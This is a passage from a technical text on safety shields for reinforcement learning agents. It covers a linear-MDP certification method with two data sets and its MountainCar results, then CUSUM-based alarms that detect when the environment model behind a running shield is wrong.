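To estimate such probabilities from limited data, Hashimoto and colleagues assume a linear MDP. A known function φ(x, u) describes each state x and action u by a list of d numbers, called features. Every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The probability that the next state lies in a given set is then also a weighted sum, so the algorithm can estimate its weights θ by a form of least squares. It uses a cautious lower estimate,

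ℓ(x, u) = θ̂ · φ(x, u) − β · σ(x, u),

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ, σ is large where data are scarce and β sets the level of confidence.

For N = 1, each update works as follows:

1. The agent collects data under the current shield.
2. Starting from the whole region that the specification allows, the algorithm removes every state where no action has ℓ of at least 1 − ε. It then repeats the calculation for the smaller set until nothing changes. The result is the proposal.
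3. New rollouts supply the certification data.
4. The algorithm computes ℓ once more for the proposed set, using only the new data. The proposal passes if every state in it still has an action with ℓ of at least 1 − ε.
5. If the proposal passes and contains the old safe set, it replaces the old set. The new table of allowed actions comes from the certification data.

The second data set is necessary because the lower estimate is reliable only for a set chosen before looking at the data. The search in step 2 tries many sets on the same data, so it tends to find one that happens to look safer than it is. For the same reason, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the ten actions with a true risk of 8 per cent would pass. If an action that passed had to pass again on 50 new attempts, that chance would fall to 21 per cent.

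The proposed set is fixed before the certification data are collected, so the lower estimate applies. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an unsafe set passes the test with probability at most 1 − η, where η is the chosen confidence. This bound requires the certification rollouts to come from a separate copy of the environment, with its own random seed and a fixed policy. The learner must not train on these rollouts, and each update needs a new batch.

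Requiring the new set to contain the old one also solves the switching problem, because an agent inside the old set is already inside the new one. But the shield then can't withdraw a set it accepted by mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this requirement as an optional protection against noisy estimates.

The other assumptions are also demanding. The method needs a finite number of actions and an initial safe set, with actions that keep the agent inside it. For N = 1, the guarantee covers only the next step. With ε = 0.01, the agent could leave the set within 100 steps with a probability of up to 63 per cent. If it does, the algorithm ends or resets the run, which is easy in a simulator but not on a road. For a longer horizon, the proof holds only if there is separate data for each step and the agent does not choose freely among the permitted actions each time. The theorem does not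 cover the certification rollouts, which may have to visit states outside the old safe set.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. They removed the usual limits on position and speed so that violations would be visible. They used 108 features and a grid of 6,000 points. They ran two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield, and counted a run as safe only if it had no violation in 4,000 training steps.

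| Learner | Safe runs, no shield | Safe runs, shield | Runs that reached the goal, no shield | Same, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is large, but the results do not test the theorem. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the parameter for the confidence term instead of using the value the theory requires. The test environment, MountainCar, also violates the linear assumption. With the smooth features the theory assumes, transition probabilities have to change gradually from state to state, but MountainCar is deterministic, so its probabilities jump from 0 to 1. All 30 runs were safe, but at 95 per cent confidence this is still compatible with a violation in up to 9.5 per cent of runs.

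They leave precise accounting of confidence across repeated updates to future work. The series above would give a simple version. If the kth certification test, counting failed ones, allows an error probability of δ · 6/(π²k²), the probability of ever accepting an unsafe set is at most δ.

### Alarms while the shield is running

After the switch, every new log entry can be used to test the model. The simplest check raises an alarm at any transition that the model excludes, as do the model monitors of Fulton and Platzer and the Environment Checker of Georgescu and colleagues.

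If a transition that the model allows becomes more frequent, only a statistical test can detect the change. Pranger and colleagues suggest testing each state and action separately, or monitoring a summary such as the average queue length if there is too little data for separate tests. To monitor the summary, they propose CUSUM, a standard method that adds up evidence of a change. They intended it to avoid unnecessary updates, and give no figures for how quickly it would detect a change.

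Suppose CUSUM is used to detect a rise in the risk of sliding in the wet aisle from 1 to 10 per cent. After the rise, a slide is ten times as likely, and a crossing without one is slightly less likely. CUSUM scores each outcome by the logarithm of its probability after the rise divided by its probability before. After rescaling, a slide adds 24 points and an uneventful crossing subtracts 1, but the total never falls below 0. If the alarm is set at 40 points, a second slide triggers it when there have been at most eight uneventful crossings since the first.

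While the risk is still 1 per cent, this test gives a false alarm about once in 1,150 crossings. After the risk rises to 10 per cent, the alarm takes 25 crossings on average, during which the robot slides about 2.5 times. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

A rarer danger takes much longer to detect. If the risk rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, a test with the same proportions takes about 2,500 crossings, but the average number of slides before the alarm is still about 2.5. If a single slide is unacceptable, the test must monitor something that happens more often and earlier, such as brief losses of grip.

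An alarm can stop exploration, start a backup policy or restore an earlier shield, but it cannot undo the step that triggered it. Suppose the tank's refined shield permits opening the valve at 97 litres, and the log then records a rise from 60 to 63. The agent can return to the shield with ten-litre cells, which is safe against surges of 3 litres. The switch works even if the tank is already at 97 litres, because the agent can close the valve.

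However, the alarm shows only that the 2-litre limit was wrong, not what the true limit is. If a surge can add 11 litres, the old shield is unsafe too, because it permits opening at 89. To restore the guarantee, the designer needs a new limit supported by evidence, for example from a flow limiter.
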